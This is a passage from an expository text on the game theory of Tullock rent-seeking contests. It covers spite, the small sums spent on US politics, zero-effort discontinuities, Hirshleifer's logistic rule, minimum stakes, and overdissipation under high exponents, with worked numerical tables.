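V × (x − y) / (x + y) − (x − y)

Setting the marginal return to zero gives

2V × y / (x + y)² = 1

The only change from the ordinary contest is a factor of 2. Any share A gains is lost by B, so a contestant who wants to maximize the gap between them counts it twice. Two such contestants behave exactly like ordinary ones competing for a prize of 2V, so each spends 2V/4 = V/2.

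Starting from 1 each, the best replies are now 13.1, 38.1, 49.2 and finally 50.

Most rivals probably fall somewhere between caring only about themselves and caring only about the gap between their payoffs. Suppose each contestant adds *a* times the rival's payoff to their own, where *a* is negative for spite and positive for goodwill. The same calculation gives an equilibrium effort of (1 − *a*)V/4. With a prize of 100, each spends 50 if *a* is −1, 25 if *a* is 0 and 12.5 if *a* is 1/2. Effort approaches zero as *a* approaches 1, the point at which contestants care about each other as much as themselves. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, prove that mutual goodwill can only help the contestants and mutual spite can only harm them, and point out that this isn't true of games in general.

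Contestants may act as if they wanted to finish ahead of their rivals even when they feel no spite. In *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) show that a Tullock contest has evolutionarily stable behaviour that differs from the Nash equilibrium. Behaviour is evolutionarily stable, roughly, if a lone deviator can't earn more than the rest once everyone has adopted it. In the proportional contest, this means each contestant spends V/n. With two contestants that is 50, compared with 25 in the Nash equilibrium, but with a hundred it is 1 compared with 0.99, because hurting one rival among many does little for anyone's rank.

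Evolutionary stability is a reasonable guide where firms that earn less than their rivals close down, or where people copy whoever did best, but it is less convincing as a general account. Sano objects that the imitation behind it can leave contestants worse off than if they had not entered. At r = 1 contestants just break even, but the objection is stronger at exponents above 1, where the stable efforts can add up to more than the prize.

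Spending can also change when contestants overestimate the effect of their own effort, according to work co-written by Sekeris (2025). If their overconfidence is small relative to the number of contestants, more of it raises equilibrium effort, but if it is large, more of it lowers effort, perhaps because they believe they have nearly won.

### The small sums spent on politics

The proportional contest model predicts that equal rivals will together spend at least half the prize's value on effort. Tullock noticed that political spending falls short of this. In 1972 he asked why American campaigns attracted so little money when government decisions were worth so much, and economists now call this discrepancy the Tullock paradox.

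*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) compares campaign contributions from several industries with what those industries received from the federal government. The last column shows contributions as a percentage of the amount received.

| Industry | Contributions | Federal money or benefits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, 2000 | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement | 0.01% |
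| Oil and gas, 2000 | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | 2% |
| Crops, 2000 | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | 0.015% |
| Dairy, 2000 | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports | 0.13% |
| Sugar, 1985 | $192,000 | Over $5 billion in five years | 0.004% |

These ratios exaggerate the paradox. A defence contractor has to build the weapons, so its prize is the extra profit, not the value of the contract. Contributions are also only part of the effort: in 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as they gave through political action committees, the funds that American companies and unions use for campaign donations. But multiplying the dairy figure by ten still gives only 1.3 per cent.

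In the basic contest, equilibrium effort rises in proportion to the prize, so contestants dissipate the same share of a hundred-dollar prize as of a billion-dollar one. The size of the prizes therefore doesn't explain why groups spend less than half of what they stand to win. Repeated play might explain part of the shortfall, since many of the same groups lobby Congress year after year and could collude to spend less. But collusion becomes harder as the number of contestants grows, and thousands of groups lobby.

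Ansolabehere and colleagues think that most campaign money isn't effort in a contest. Of the $3 billion that candidates, parties and organisations raised for the 2000 elections, about $2.4 billion came from individuals, who gave an average of about $115. The researchers compare this to giving to charity, in that people give because they enjoy taking part, and give more when their incomes rise. In elections for state governor, spending rose with personal income, and the size of the state's budget made no further difference.

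They also doubt that contributions buy much. In about three quarters of the earlier estimates they collected, money from political action committees had no statistically significant effect on how legislators voted, or an effect in the wrong direction. In their own analysis, the effect vanished once they compared each legislator's votes only with that legislator's own votes at other times. If a donation barely changes the chance of winning, a profit-seeking group has little reason to give more, however large the prize. This explains campaign contributions well, but it explains less about lobbying, where the groups spend most of their money.

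Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, keep the proportional rule and change how contestants value what they win. They assume diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar of winnings is worth less to the contestant than the one before. If a share of z is worth v(z), and each unit of effort still costs 1, then in a share contest

Dissipation = [(n − 1)/n] × v′(V/n)

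The first factor is the usual one. The second, v′(V/n), is the value of one more dollar to a contestant who already has an equal share of the prize. That dollar is worth a lot when the prize is small, so contestants compete hard for it, but it is worth very little to them when the prize is huge.

Suppose two contestants value a share of z at 20√z, so that v′(z) = 10/√z. Together they spend 250 per cent of a prize of 8 and 100 per cent of a prize of 50. Dissipation falls to 50 per cent at 200, 5 per cent at 20,000 and 0.5 per cent at 2 million. Dickson and colleagues can thus explain both low spending on large political prizes and heavy spending on small laboratory ones with a single assumption. Spending 250 per cent of a prize is consistent with the rule that nobody expects a loss in equilibrium, because these contestants value the prize at more than its monetary value.

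The weak point is the assumption that contestants value winnings and effort on separate scales. This is natural when the effort is a lobbyist's own time, but harder to accept when a company spends money to win money, since the last dollar it wins is worth the same as the last dollar it spends. Dickson and colleagues reply that decision-makers may care about status or prestige as well as profit, and that the reward may arrive long after the expense. The explanation is still very flexible. For a prize of $5 billion, the formula 20√z predicts dissipation of 0.01 per cent, not far from the figure for sugar, but 20 was chosen to give round numbers, and another constant would fit another industry just as well. Testing the idea would require measuring how contestants value their winnings without inferring it from what they spend.

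Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, offers an explanation for the low estimates of dissipation that doesn't depend on tastes. Several interest groups can often win at once, as when a government grants more than one of them a favour. In Leppälä's model, having several winners can account for the low estimates, but it also increases the groups' total effort and the social waste. Low spending relative to the value of the prizes therefore doesn't prove that the contest wastes little.

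## The contestant who invests nothing

A contestant who spends nothing gets nothing if any rival spends something. If firm A spends 0 and firm B spends any positive amount y, even one cent, A's share is 0 / (0 + y) = 0 and B's is y / (0 + y) = 1.

### The jump at zero

Suppose neither firm has lobbied for the licence, and the government is about to toss a coin for it. Each firm's expected reward is 50. If B now spends one cent, its reward jumps to 100 and A's drops to 0.

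| Efforts of A and B | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 and 0.01 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 and 0 | 50 (coin toss) | 50 (coin toss) |

A's first cent has no such effect if B is already spending. When B spends 20, A's reward rises smoothly from 0 at an effort of 0 to 0.05 at 0.01 and 4.8 at 1. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, note that the contest is discontinuous only where both efforts are zero. An all-pay auction is discontinuous at every tie, as *Success in contests* points out, because the slightest extra effort turns even odds into a certain win.

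### When nobody invests

The formula is undefined when both efforts are zero, so a tie rule applies, usually an equal split. *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests* (Lagziel, 2025) also allows a rule that gives every contestant zero. A third rule could let an existing holder keep the prize unless somebody challenges for it.

| If nobody invests | A's reward | B's reward | B's gain from spending a cent |
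|---|---|---|---|
| The firms split the prize | 50 | 50 | About 50 |
| Neither firm gets the prize | 0 | 0 | About 100 |
| A already holds the prize and keeps it | 100 | 0 | About 100 |

In the second row, it makes no difference to the firms whether the government cancels the licence or keeps it for a state importer. The choice matters to everyone else because only cancelling the licence destroys its value.

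None of these rules makes it an equilibrium for both firms to invest nothing. The two rewards at (0, 0) add up to at most 100, so at least one firm receives 50 or less, and that firm could net almost 100 by investing one cent. Each firm therefore invests 25 in equilibrium, whichever rule applies. The tie rule matters more to firms trying to cooperate, because they can both invest nothing and still share the prize only if the rule splits an uncontested prize.

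Some contests can also end in a draw when both sides have tried hard. A boxing champion usually keeps the title after a drawn fight, and until 2016 weightlifting gave ties to the lighter athlete. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, study how such rules affect effort. In one of the contests they consider, A exerts effort x and B exerts effort y. A wins outright with probability x / (x + 3y), B wins outright with probability y / (y + 3x), and otherwise they draw. The 3 is one possible value of a constant that sets how common draws are. With equal efforts, each wins a quarter of the time and they draw half the time. But if A makes no effort, B wins for certain, so A gains nothing even from a rule that awards every draw to A.

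For two contestants who both value the prize at 100, the formula gives an effort of 18.75 each, whichever of them is awarded draws. The rule for draws has no effect here because draws are most likely when efforts are equal, and near that peak a small change in effort barely alters their probability. The rule matters when the contestants value the prize differently. If A values it at 200 and B at 100, their efforts are 24.5 and 12.2 when A is awarded draws, but 48 and 24 when B is.

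### Why a scale-invariant rule has to jump

The jump follows from scale invariance. Let p(x, y) be A's share under any rule that depends only on the ratio of efforts, splits the prize between equal efforts and gives all of it to a sole investor. For every positive number λ,

p(λ, λ) = p(1, 1) = 1/2

p(λ, 0) = p(1, 0) = 1

As λ shrinks towards zero, both pairs of efforts approach (0, 0), but A's share stays at 1/2 along one path and at 1 along the other. The share therefore jumps at (0, 0), whatever value the rule assigns there.

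Any other share can also occur with efforts arbitrarily close to zero. For example, efforts of 3λ and 2λ give A 60 per cent however small the positive number λ is. Corchón concludes that a scale-invariant rule must jump at the origin unless it ignores effort altogether, and calls this unpleasant.

### No best reply to zero

If B spends nothing, A's payoff is 90 when A spends 10, 99 when A spends 1 and 99.99 when A spends 0.01. A can halve any positive amount and still win the same prize. But if A also spends nothing, its payoff falls to 50 under the usual tie rule. A can get as close to 100 as it likes without reaching it, so it has no best reply. The exception is a tie rule that gives A the whole prize when nobody invests, since A then does best to spend nothing.

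The earlier formula for the best reply, √(Vy) − y, shows how sensitive contestants are near this point. A's best reply to an effort of 0.01 is 0.99, which is 99 times as much. A's best reply to an effort of 0.0001 is 0.0999, which is 999 times as much.

### Neither peace nor surrender

Hirshleifer explains that peace, where neither side spends anything, cannot be an equilibrium in a two-player Tullock contest. Either side could take the whole prize with a tiny effort.

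The second case is one-sided submission, in which A spends something and B spends nothing. This can't be an equilibrium, because A would still be certain to win with half the effort. Even if B has a good reason to stay out, for instance because A is spending more than the prize is worth to B, A would do better by spending less. The argument doesn't depend on how much each side values the prize, so it applies even to very unequal opponents. With three or more contestants, a weak one may choose to stay out, because the others still have to compete with each other.

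*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) applies the same reasoning to two players who fight several battles at once. In any equilibrium in fixed efforts, both players put some effort into every battle. A player who was alone in a battle could reduce their effort without changing the outcome, and if neither player had entered, either could gain by making a tiny effort.

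### Hirshleifer's objection

Hirshleifer thinks these results count against the Tullock formula, because people do sometimes keep the peace or surrender. A nation may surrender even to an enemy it has no hope of appeasing if it expects to keep something. It often can, because the victor must spend resources to find and extract the spoils, even when nobody resists.

*The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) repeats the objection and adds examples from military history. It cites Sun Tzu's advice to subdue the enemy without fighting, and periods when defenders had the advantage, including medieval Europe and the First World War. Those periods are weaker evidence that a contestant who does nothing can keep part of the prize. They show that attackers don't always win, but an army in a trench is still putting in a great deal of effort.

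The objection is also more convincing for some prizes than for others. A conquered population still has its houses and fields, and the conqueror can't easily take all of them. But a firm that never applies for an import licence has no part of the prize to begin with, so it may get exactly zero.

### A rule based on the difference in effort

Hirshleifer's alternative is the difference rule whose chances appeared earlier beside those of the Tullock contest. It uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

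A's share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k sets how sharply a contestant's share of the prize responds to a lead in spending. With k = 0.04, a contestant who spends nothing gets 49 per cent of the prize against a rival who spends 1, 27 per cent against one who spends 25, and 12 per cent against one who spends 50.

If s is A's share, the reward from a little more effort is

A's marginal return = V × k × s × (1 − s)

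The marginal return to effort is greatest when the shares are equal, where it equals Vk/4. If the prize V is at most 4/k, the marginal return never exceeds the marginal cost of 1, so both sides do best to spend nothing.

In Hirshleifer's example of peace, k is 0.04 and both sides value the prize at 100. Neither spends anything, and each has a payoff of 50. The example is exactly on the boundary, because 4/0.04 is 100. At a prize of 101, the first bit of effort would return slightly more than it costs, and the peace would end.

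In his example of surrender, k is again 0.04, but A values the prize at 400 and B at 100. If B spends nothing, A keeps spending until its marginal return, 400 × 0.04 × s × (1 − s), falls to 1, which happens at a share of 0.933 and an effort of 65.8. B's share is 0.067, and its marginal return is only 0.25, so B has no reason to start spending. A's payoff is 307.4 and B's is 6.7. In a Tullock contest with the same values, A would spend 64 and B would spend 16, and B's payoff would be 4.

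In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) works out what happens at other values. Under the logistic rule, a contestant's best reply is either to spend nothing or to outspend the rival by a fixed margin. When A's value is 400, B spends nothing until its own value reaches about 137, above which it sometimes spends a positive amount.

Suppose B values the prize at 150. By Ewerhart's formulas, A then spends about 79 every time. B spends nothing 81 per cent of the time and about 112 otherwise, and either choice gives B an average payoff of 6. Ewerhart calls this pattern insurgency. When the two values are high and close together, both sides vary their spending at random, a pattern he calls war.

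### What the difference rule gives up

In the Tullock contest, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, whatever it is worth. Under the logistic rule, their spending is not a fixed share of the prize. With k fixed at 0.04, neither spends anything when the prize is 100, but they fight over a prize of 1,000. Anyone applying the logistic rule therefore needs to estimate k in real money, while the proportional contest has no such constant.

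The rule also has no equilibrium in which both sides spend steadily. At any pair of efforts, an extra unit changes the shares by the same amount whichever side spends it. If the sides value the prize differently, their marginal returns therefore can't both equal the marginal cost of 1. If they value it equally, each wants either to drop out or to outspend the other, and they can't both be ahead. The rule therefore poorly describes two firms that each maintain a lobbying office year after year.

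Larger contests have the same problem. Ewerhart and Sun (2020), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that at most one contestant spends anything unless the outcome responds quite sharply to effort, in which case some contestants randomise. *The Power of Passivity* starts from the result that however sharp the response (however large k is), every contestant, with at most one exception, spends zero at least part of the time.

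Hirshleifer points out that both sides can again settle on steady spending if each unit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose an effort of x costs x²/2, so the marginal cost is x. With k = 0.04 and a prize of 100, each side then chooses an effort of 1. But peace, with both sides spending nothing, can no longer hold, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing.

There is a cost to staying with ratios too. Hirshleifer wanted a rule under which each extra soldier adds more than the last until the armies are equal. Ewerhart proves that no smooth scale-invariant rule can do this if it treats the sides alike and always rewards extra effort. To see why, let f(t) be A's share when A's effort is t times B's. Swapping the sides swaps the shares, so f(t) + f(1/t) = 1. Differentiating twice and setting t = 1 gives

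f″(1) = −f′(1)

Since more effort helps, f′(1) is positive and f″(1) is negative. At equal efforts, each extra soldier already adds less than the one before.

It is possible to remove the jump at zero and still have both sides spend steadily. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, use a polynomial for A's chance of winning. A simple case, leaving out their term for how the efforts interact, is

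A's chance = 1/2 + (x − y) × [0.02 − 0.0002(x + y)]

For a prize of 100, each contestant invests 25, as in the Tullock contest. But a contestant who invests nothing against an opponent who invests 25 still has a 12.5 per cent chance of winning. When both are at zero, the first unit of effort raises a contestant's expected winnings by about 2, instead of 50 in the Tullock contest. The drawback is that effort above 50 lowers a contestant's own chance of winning. Sorokin and Matros reply that nobody would choose such an effort, and that too much political advertising or athletic training can backfire.

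### Giving everyone a head start

A smaller change to the Tullock formula is the constant that Boudreau and Shunda add to everyone's effort to represent luck. If the constant is *a*,

A's chance or share = (x + a) / (x + y + 2a)

Amegashie (2006) introduced this rule in *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*. In the raffle, it amounts to giving everyone *a* free tickets. The denominator is never zero, so the rule needs no separate provision for when nobody invests, and the chances of winning don't jump at that point.

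When both spend nothing, the marginal return to either contestant is

V × a / (2a)² = V / (4a)

This is 1 or less when *a* is at least V/4, and peace is then an equilibrium. When *a* is smaller, each contestant buys enough tickets to bring their total, including the free ones, up to V/4. Each therefore spends V/4 − a and has a payoff of V/4 + a. The table shows the results for a prize of 100.

| Constant *a* | Return on the first unit when both are at zero | Equilibrium effort of each | Payoff of each | Share kept by spending 0 against 25 |
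|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| 1 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 14.3% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 15 | 35 | 22.2% |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 33.3% |

For n contestants and a prize of V, Boudreau and Shunda put the threshold for peace at V(n − 1)/n². With a prize of 100, the threshold is 25 for two contestants and 9 for ten. Each of the ten would also spend 9 without the free tickets.

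The constant can also lead a contestant to spend nothing. Suppose *a* is 25, A values the prize at 400 and B values it at 100. If A spends 50 and B spends nothing, A has 75 of the 100 tickets and B has 25. B's marginal return is then 0.75 per unit spent, which is less than the unit itself, so B is right not to spend.

A constant has to be large to have these effects. Free tickets worth 1 per cent of the prize reduce each contestant's spending only from 25 to 24.

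The spare tickets could also belong to the organiser. Boudreau and Shunda note that Dasgupta and Nti (1998) interpret a similar constant as the chance that nobody wins the prize. If the organiser holds one ticket, A's chance is x / (x + y + 1). A contestant who spends nothing still gets nothing, but there is now a best reply to a rival who spends nothing. With a prize of 100, that reply is 9, the same as against a rival who spends 1 in a contest without the organiser's ticket, because the organiser's ticket affects A's chance in the same way as a rival's.

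### A smallest permitted stake

The argument against peace relies on being able to break it for almost nothing. Suppose instead that a contestant must spend either zero or at least m, as when a government charges a fee to apply for a licence. Under the usual tie rule, keeping the peace gives each contestant V/2, and breaking it gives V − m. Peace is an equilibrium when

V/2 ≥ V − m

m ≥ V/2

Baye and colleagues study contests in which people can bid only whole dollars, so the smallest stake is $1. The threshold holds in their smallest cases.

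| Prize | Payoff from keeping the peace | Payoff from breaking it with a bid of 1 | Equilibria in fixed bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Both bid 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Both bid 0, both bid 1, or one bids 0 and the other bids 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | Peace is not one of them |

With a prize of 2, the smallest positive bid, 1, is exactly half the prize, and peace, where both players bid 0, is one of several equilibria. Surrender, where one player bids 1 and the other bids 0, is another, because the bidder can no longer halve the bid. With a prize of 3, peace is not an equilibrium, and both players bid 1 in the proportional contest. Baye and colleagues solve a version of this contest that cubes each bid before taking the ratio. They find an equilibrium in which each player bids 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7, and 2 with probability 3/7.

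Real money comes in units far too small to deter contestants from investing. Baye and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Millner and Pratt in which the prize was worth 80 of the smallest units. For the contestants to invest nothing, the smallest possible stake would have had to be 40 units.

A minimum stake that is too low can leave firms worse off than having no minimum. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. With no minimum, each spends 25 and has a payoff of 25. With a minimum of 49, each firm would have a payoff of 50 if neither paid, but a firm that paid alone would have 51. Both firms therefore pay 49, and each has a payoff of 1. With a minimum of 51, a firm that paid alone would have a payoff of only 49, so neither pays and each has a payoff of 50.

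The tie rule now affects the outcome, which it didn't when firms could spend any amount. Suppose the minimum is 51 and the government withholds the licence if nobody applies. If neither firm applies, both earn zero, so either would gain by paying 51 for a prize of 100. Once one firm has paid, the other would lose 1 by paying too, since half the prize is worth 50. One firm therefore pays 51 and gets the licence, and the other stays out.

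Lagziel's version requires everyone to spend at least a fixed positive amount. Both contestants spend only that minimum if it is at least a quarter of the prize (V/4), where the marginal return on spending has fallen to 1. For a prize of 100, this threshold is 25 each, which is what they would have spent without a minimum.

Lagziel also shows that the logistic rule is a Tullock contest with a minimum effort. If X = e^(kx) and Y = e^(ky), the logistic share becomes X / (X + Y), the ordinary proportional formula. A contestant who invests nothing has X = 1, because e^0 = 1, so even someone who does nothing in Hirshleifer's contest holds one ticket. Each further ticket takes less effort than the one before. With k = 0.04, going from one ticket to two takes 17.3 units of effort, and so does going from 100 to 200.

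## The exponent that sets how sharply reward follows effort

Tullock's general formula raises each contestant's effort to a power r before comparing them:

A's chance or share = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Dividing A's chance by B's cancels the denominator:

A's chance / B's chance = (x / y)^r

The ratio of two contestants' chances of winning equals the ratio of their efforts only when r = 1. If A exerts twice as much effort as B, A's chance is twice B's at r = 1, four times B's at r = 2, and 1.41 times B's at r = 0.5. With more than two contestants, the same relationship holds for every pair, regardless of how much effort the others exert.

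In the licence example, r could describe how carefully the official compares the two firms' applications. If the official only skims them, a better application helps a little, and r is low. If the official checks every page, even a slightly better application will usually win, and r is high.

### What a small lead is worth

The table gives A's chance of winning when A spends a little more than B, or twice as much.

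| Exponent r | A spends 1% more | A spends 10% more | A spends twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 61.7% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 72.2% | 99.9% |
| Without limit (all-pay auction) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are the same at every level of spending, because scale invariance holds for all exponents. When efforts are nearly equal, a 1 per cent lead adds about r/4 of a percentage point to a contestant's chance of winning. The exponent r would have to be about 23 for a 10 per cent lead to give a 90 per cent chance.

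A high exponent r can turn a small percentage lead in effort into a large payoff gap, which the proportional contest (r = 1) never does. With efforts of 11 and 10 and a prize of 100, the payoff gap is 3.8 at r = 1, 8.5 at r = 2, 22.4 at r = 5 and 43.3 at r = 10. The gap can be large even when total effort is high. If A's effort is 55 and B's is 50, A's payoff is slightly below B's at r = 1 but 39.3 above it at r = 10.

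### Early units that earn little

Write p for A's chance of winning. Differentiating the formula gives the reward from a very small addition to A's effort:

A's marginal return = V × r × p(1 − p) / x

At r = 1 this is the earlier formula, V × y / (x + y)². The exponent matters most for a contestant who is just starting to spend against an active rival. When r is below 1, the first tiny amount of effort has an enormous return per unit. The return starts at V / y when r = 1 and at zero when r is above 1.

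The next table shows A's reward when B spends 50 and the prize is 100.

| A's effort | Reward at r = 1 | Gain from the last 10 units | Reward at r = 3 | Gain from the last 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 28.6 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 37.5 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 44.4 | 6.9 | 33.9 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 16.1 |
| 60 | 54.5 | 4.5 | 63.3 | 13.3 |
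| 70 | 58.3 | 3.8 | 73.3 | 9.9 |

A's first ten units of effort earn more than any later ten when r = 1, but they earn only 0.8 when r = 3. At r = 3, A loses money at any positive effort below 50.

For any r above 1, each unit adds more than the last until A's chance reaches

(r − 1) / (2r)

If B's effort is fixed and r is above 1, A's returns to effort increase at first and then diminish. They start to diminish when A's chance of winning reaches 25 per cent at r = 2, 33 per cent at r = 3 and 45 per cent at r = 10. This threshold is always below 50 per cent, so returns are already diminishing by the time A matches B's effort.

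### Two equal rivals

In equilibrium a contestant's marginal return equals 1. Two contestants who spend the same amount each have p = 1/2, so

V × r × (1/4) / x = 1

Effort of each = rV / 4

Payoff of each = V/2 − rV/4 = V(2 − r) / 4

For a prize of 100:

| Exponent r | Effort of each | Total effort | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
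| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 150 | −25 |

The last row is not an equilibrium. At the effort where the marginal return is 1, a contestant can't gain from a small change in effort but may gain from a large one. At r = 3, a firm that spends 75 against a rival's 75 expects to lose 25, whereas it would lose nothing by spending nothing.

At r = 2 the equilibrium only just holds. If B spends 50 and A spends x, A's payoff works out as

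−x(x − 50)² / (x² + 2500)

This is zero when A spends 0 or 50, and negative at every other effort. A therefore can't do better than spending 50, but would do equally well by staying out.

Above r = 2 there is no equilibrium in fixed efforts. The two firms' marginal returns share the factor p(1 − p), so both can equal 1 only if the firms exert equal effort, and that effort must be rV/4. The earlier argument about one-sided submission rules out an equilibrium in which one firm spends nothing.

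At r = 3, the firms' best replies move in a cycle. If B spends 50, A does best to spend about 65. B then does best to stay out, because neither firm gains by competing when its rival spends more than about 53. Once B is out, A can cut its effort to almost nothing. B can then return and outspend A at little expense, and spending starts to climb again.

### More contestants, lower limits

The formula for the marginal return also holds for more than two contestants. Setting it equal to 1 gives x = V × r × p(1 − p). A contestant's expected winnings are V × p, so anyone who spends a positive amount in equilibrium spends this fraction of them:

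Effort / expected winnings = r(1 − p)

No contestant will knowingly spend more than they expect to win, so the fraction can't be above 1. With n equal contestants, p is 1/n, which gives

r(n − 1)/n ≤ 1

r ≤ n / (n − 1)

| Contestants | Highest exponent with equal fixed efforts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

The proportional contest is within the limit for any number of contestants. Up to the limit, each contestant spends rV(n − 1)/n² and has a payoff of V/n − rV(n − 1)/n². *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) collects these results and adds that each contestant's payoff is zero when the exponent is above the limit.

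The limit applies to equilibria in which everyone spends the same. Suppose three contestants compete for a prize of 100 at r = 1.6. If two of them spend 40 each, they each have a payoff of 10, and the third would lose money by spending anything. Two contestants spending 40 each and the third spending nothing is an equilibrium in fixed efforts, although the rules don't determine which of the three stays out.

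The limit also restricts how much a small lead can matter. When r is low enough for two equal rivals to settle on a steady level of spending, a 10 per cent lead gives at most a 54.8 per cent chance of winning. A small lead is nearly decisive only when r is too high for equal rivals to settle on such a level.

### The dispute over overdissipation

Tullock treated the last row of the two-player table as a real possibility. In 1980, and in several later articles, he argued that when the exponent is high, rivals might together spend more than the prize is worth. Economists call this overdissipation.

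Tullock knew that people entering such a contest could expect to lose money. If everyone who enters expects a loss, nobody should enter. But if nobody enters, a single contestant could take the prize with a trivial effort, so somebody should enter. Tullock concluded that an expected loss doesn't prove that people will stay away. In *Rents, dissipation and lost treasures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi (2005) call this puzzle Tullock's paradox, a name that other economists use for the small sums spent on politics.

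They also describe how overdissipation could happen. Contestants might start by spending less than the prize is worth, then gradually add more. Money already spent is gone whether or not they continue, so each small addition can look worthwhile even after the total has passed the value of the prize.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries argued in 1994 that the apparent overdissipation came from a mathematical mistake. Above r = 2, the effort rV/4 isn't a best reply, so the sum of two such efforts doesn't predict what rational contestants would spend. They proved that two equal contestants still have an equilibrium in which each chooses an effort at random and total spending equals the prize on average.

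This fits the earlier result that, at any exponent, average total spending in a Nash equilibrium can't exceed the prize. Tullock was right that it isn't stable for everyone to enter with a fixed effort or for everyone to stay out. But the paradox disappears when contestants randomise, because a contestant who doesn't know what a rival will spend can be willing either to spend heavily or to hold back. The story about adding to past spending describes a different game, in which contestants move more than once, and someone who foresaw the escalation would have reason not to begin.

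Contestants can spend more than the prize in a particular contest even if they don't on average. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1997, published in a journal in 1999), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, call Tullock's original analysis "technically flawed" but show that rational rivals can often spend more than the prize between them. In an all-pay auction with two equal contestants, this happens half the time. As the number of contestants grows without limit, the frequency falls to about 44 per cent.

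### A random equilibrium worked through

The whole-dollar contest that Baye, Kovenock and de Vries solve, with r = 3 and a prize of 3, is small enough to check by hand. In equilibrium, players bid 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The table gives a player's chance of winning with each possible bid. The last two columns average over the rival's random choice.

| Bid | Against 0 | Against 1 | Against 2 | Average chance | Expected payoff |
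|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 3/42 | 3/14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 17/42 | 3/14 |
| 2 | 1 | 8/9 | 1/2 | 31/42 | 3/14 |

Bids of 0, 1 and 2 all have an expected payoff of 3/14, or about 0.21, so a player may as well choose among them at random. A bid of 3 would lose 0.34 on average. Choosing 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 makes the rival indifferent among those bids too.

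Each player bids 9/7 on average, so together they spend 18/7, or 86 per cent of the prize. Under the formula rV/4, each would bid 2.25, and together they would spend 150 per cent of the prize. Actual spending exceeds the prize only when both players bid 2, which happens with probability 9/49, or 18 per cent.

The players keep a small profit here because bids must be in whole dollars. A player who bids 0 gets half the prize whenever the rival also bids 0. When players can bid any amount, they never bid exactly 0 in a symmetric equilibrium, and the profit disappears.

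### Why rivals avoid middling efforts

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries approximated the equilibrium for unrestricted efforts by making the steps between bids smaller. In *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, Ewerhart (2014) showed that in this equilibrium, at any finite exponent above 2, two equal contestants choose only from an infinite list of separate effort levels that approach zero.

At r = 3 and with a prize of 100, each contestant spends 60.1 about 79 per cent of the time, 14.4 about 14 per cent of the time, 4.7 about 4 per cent of the time, and smaller amounts otherwise. Average spending is 50. Each of these amounts has an expected payoff of zero against a rival who randomises in the same way.

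A contestant who spent 35 instead would lose about 2.2 on average, which Ewerhart calls the cost of being "halfhearted". An effort of 35 has only a 16 per cent chance of winning against a rival who spends 60.1, and it is more than a contestant needs to beat one who spends 14.4.

The next table uses Ewerhart's numerical solutions for a prize of 100. The last column, derived from those solutions, gives the chance that the two contestants together spend more than 100.

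| Exponent r | Largest effort | How often | Second largest | How often | Total exceeds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 55.6 | 89% | 7.2 | 9% | 79% |
| 3 | 60.1 | 79% | 14.4 | 14% | 63% |
| 4 | 67.0 | 65% | 26.7 | 19% | 42% |
| 5 | 71.9 | 55% | 36.2 | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 83.9 | 31% | 61.8 | 16% | 47% |

Overspending is most frequent when r is just above 2, but it is also slight there. At r = 2.5 both contestants usually spend 55.6, for a total of 111. The frequency doesn't fall steadily as r rises. At r = 4 the total exceeds 100 only when both contestants choose the largest effort, while at r = 5 it also exceeds 100 when one chooses the largest and the other the second largest.

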